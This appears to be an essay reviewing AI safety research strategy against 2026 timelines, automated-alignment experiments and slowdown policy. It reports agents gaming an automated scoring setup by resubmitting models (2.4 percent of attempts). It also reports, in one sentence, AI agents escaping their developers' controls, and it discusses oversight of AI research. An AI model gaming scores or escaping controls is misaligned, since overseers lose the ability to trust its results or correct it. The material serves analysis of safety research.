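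Another reader guessed that short timelines make long-range theory about ten times less useful, mainly because it takes time away from work on current models or policy. If the theory in the example kept only a tenth of its value, it would have to be worth about nine times as much as the applied project. The same reader warned that a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe in the hand-off. Someone else objected that the AI doing the research might be misaligned, in which case nobody could trust its results.

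### Forethought's comparison of timelines

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered which timelines people should plan for. It separated the probability of a timeline from its leverage, which is how much good a person could do if that timeline turned out to be correct. It compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

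People often say that the shortest timeline deserves the most attention because the danger is greater and fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover by AI does more good if the world would otherwise go well:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two of its researchers each estimated the last term by multiplying four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge. Both estimates were highest for 2035. One researcher put the value of the future 29 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other put it 54 percent higher. They thought very rapid progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power, while a long delay would make China more likely to lead. By these estimates, reducing takeover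 risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet that condition, but doubts that funders do, since it takes time to spend large sums well. It concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably has the highest leverage if timelines are 2 to 10 years, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer end, and that work to improve a future without a takeover probably has the highest leverage if they are more than ten years.

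Forethought called this a rough note, and its researchers described several of their numbers as guesses. They said the same exercise on another day might have put the shortest timeline first. One researcher's figure for 2045 also seems to be wrong, since the four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not the stated 0.14, but correcting it doesn't change the order.

The analysis supports the DeepMind team's preference for results within two to five years, though it doesn't directly compare theory with experiments. A theory that needs twenty years could matter only on the longest timeline, where Forethought thinks efforts to prevent a takeover achieve less, unless there is a hand-off, which could make the theory useful by 2035. Critch's concern about the economy is closer to Forethought's second kind of work, which does most good on long timelines. But how much good work could do on a timeline has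 to be weighed against how likely that timeline is, and Critch expected AGI too soon to have much reason to plan for 2045.

### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI can do research without human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault at once, for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive its scores on three to five public tests. Each score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

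share achieved = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not known about. The methods also worked on larger models and, for almost all the faults, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was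 the best of about 150 attempts.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is closer to the hand-off many researchers expect, in which each model helps align a better one, but the score covered only the same ten faults.

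Chen and colleagues' results support Nesov's claim that existing research affects what AI systems work on, at least for problems with a large literature. Agents that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which seems to count against Nesov, but all of the agents had read human research first, and it strongly influenced what they tried. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98 percent used an approach that built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 29.4 percent, though each version was run only once. Few people have published on tiling or natural latents, so an AI would find much less to read on those problems.

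Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers warned that their results may not extend to research that cannot be scored automatically.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for running the model. One question was about the personas of language models, the subject that the Center on Long-Term Risk had turned to. The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from one software bug that people had to fix. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6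 and the other 1.

The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious within ten hours. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts and found many of the faults the authors later found, but the agent added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model had similar problems. The sample was very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

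Both experiments relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that by early December he was mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with newer models, so its negative result may not hold for long.

### What AI can take over

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which helps to explain why the two experiments went so differently. A task is crisp if experts can reliably check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if there is no clear standard for success. Alignment research includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is often wrong. Researchers can't safely find out whether an AI is dangerous by releasing it, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, such as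 tests on weaker models.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI will make such errors harder to catch even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards it for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Combining results is also risky because their errors may be related. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 20 percent chance of missing a fault. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance that they all miss the fault is at least 5 percent. Copies of one AI model are particularly likely to share an assumption.

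This strengthens Wentworth's reason for staying with theory, which is that people must understand alignment well enough to judge what AI produces. It also supports Jurkovic's advice to study delegation itself. Bowkis and colleagues want more research on training AI to do fuzzy tasks well and on breaking those tasks into parts that people can check.

A hand-off looks most promising in mathematics. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem in number theory. Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the software-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An AI that can do this could probably prove many of the theorems that Demski still needs for tiling. But Demski doubted that such theorems alone would show whether people can trust AI. A theorist preparing for a hand-off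 might therefore do best to leave the proofs to AI and work on formulating the theorems.

The same reasoning raises a problem for some of the researchers who moved to experiments. The DeepMind team chose proxy tasks because they are measurable, but measurable tasks are also the easiest to automate. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for their human researchers. Choosing a task that represents the danger well still takes the kind of judgement that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked, but improving a score on that task may soon need few people.

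### Which decisions were sound at the time

Nobody at MIRI could have known any of this in June 2024. Its leaders had good reason to stop paying for research they had lost hope in. Unless they had reasons MIRI did not publish, their refusal even to sponsor the group is harder to defend, because a small chance of a successful hand-off could have justified the small expense.

The DeepMind team's decision to drop autoencoders made sense whether AI forecasts were short or long. So did Barnes's move to evaluations in 2022, when almost nobody else was testing for dangerous AI.

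Wentworth, Lorell and Demski's choice was also defensible, partly because so few people made it. In a field of roughly 600 technical researchers, the first few to work on a neglected theory are likely to add more than the last few to join a popular line of experiments. They could also develop the theory to a point where AI might continue the work. The objection about lost hours would have been much stronger if 200 researchers had made the same choice. Someone can therefore accept the case for moving and still be glad that some theorists didn't act on it.

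### The plan of 2024 and what became of it

In his three-part *Have we already lost?*, published in April 2026, Chan described what people around him had planned two years earlier. They hoped to gain time through promises by AI companies and rules that would apply once a model became dangerous. Meanwhile, they would develop AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and methods to keep it under control. They would then use the AI's work to solve the remaining problems. They put the least effort into this last step, the hand-off, and many hoped to improvise.

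A commenter called this the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and said others had worked to keep different plans going. MIRI, for example, had a different plan. But Chan's plan does fit many of the researchers who moved to evaluations or experiments, including Chan.

Companies' safety promises held up worst. Chan had helped propose them in a post about how companies might halt development when tests found dangerous abilities. By 2026 he thought promises by individual companies were unlikely to hold. Many companies had published weaker policies than Anthropic's, some of which didn't mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had loosened its own. He thought xAI had plausibly already broken its policy. Supporting such promises was a major reason to invest in evaluations, so their failure weakens the case for moving to that work, though the tests can still inform governments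 and the public.

Chan also judged that ambitious technical research had largely been unsuccessful, citing mechanistic interpretability, ARC's theoretical work and two smaller programmes. This agrees with the DeepMind team's view, but two years is too short to fairly test research that might need ten. The second Trump administration had opposed AI safety and reversed earlier policies. Chan estimated that Anthropic had come to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, which left the field with little independence. One reader called this estimate an exaggeration, and another thought it plausible for technical work but false for policy.

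He nonetheless concluded that the field had not lost. Simple methods for aligning and controlling models had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. Models' written reasoning remained fairly honest, and there had been no deliberate attempts to sabotage the companies' work. Most government institutes and company safety teams had survived. The American public distrusted AI, though mainly because of jobs and electricity use, and real examples of danger had begun to replace abstract arguments. AI agents escaped their developers' controls later that year, so he might have been less reassuring by December.

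In Chan's account, experiments on current models did better than ambitious theory or voluntary promises. This modestly supports the researchers who moved to experiments, but Chan is one of them, and he wrote the account very quickly for a writing residency.

### Policy in 2026

By August 2026 the leading companies seemed to have slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Over a thousand employees of AI companies raised the possibility of a slowdown in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, then took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

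Later in September several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first meeting was due by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims were to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. None of this obliges either country to slow down. After President Trump and President Xi met in November, the Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements.

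At about the same time, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He added that people had to watch it and be careful. His government has been willing to discuss incidents and testing, but not a limit on how fast companies may advance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside AI companies. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could develop its successor without human involvement, and let regulators block models whose safeguards did not match their capabilities. Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from improving models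 to alignment and security. It had also adopted its own waiting period, of only 14 days.

Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserted, rather than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job. Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban instead, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That may help the bill get a hearing, but Trump could veto it.

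### What the researchers who moved contributed

The AI Futures Project has made some of the most detailed proposals for a slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and have independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move most of the computing power they use to make models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, the share used for improving capabilities falls from 64 percent to about 20 percent. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement, such as their group's Plan A or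 MIRI's draft treaty.

Their colleague Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, said Amodei's proposals were a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough. He thinks reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* credits the AI Futures Project, among others, with working out how the United States might slow down. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. It therefore expects that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think.

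Researchers who changed course had plans ready when politicians and companies began to look for them. It is much harder to show that the researchers caused that interest. In his September essay, Amodei said one of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he might have written the essay even if MIRI had never published a book.

Barnes's team has the best claim to have influenced policy, through its 2022 idea of tying companies' promises to test results. Anthropic later worked with METR on the first company policy of this kind. The voluntary version proved weak, and Amodei now wants a similar rule in law. But Barnes had turned to evaluations before ChatGPT, so this success provides little evidence about whether the later shifts were justified.

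The slowdown under discussion would also help some researchers much more than others. In the invented example, with a median forecast of three years, a one-year delay would raise the chance of finishing the applied project from 58 to 73 percent, but the chance of finishing the fifteen-year theory only from about 3 to 4 percent.
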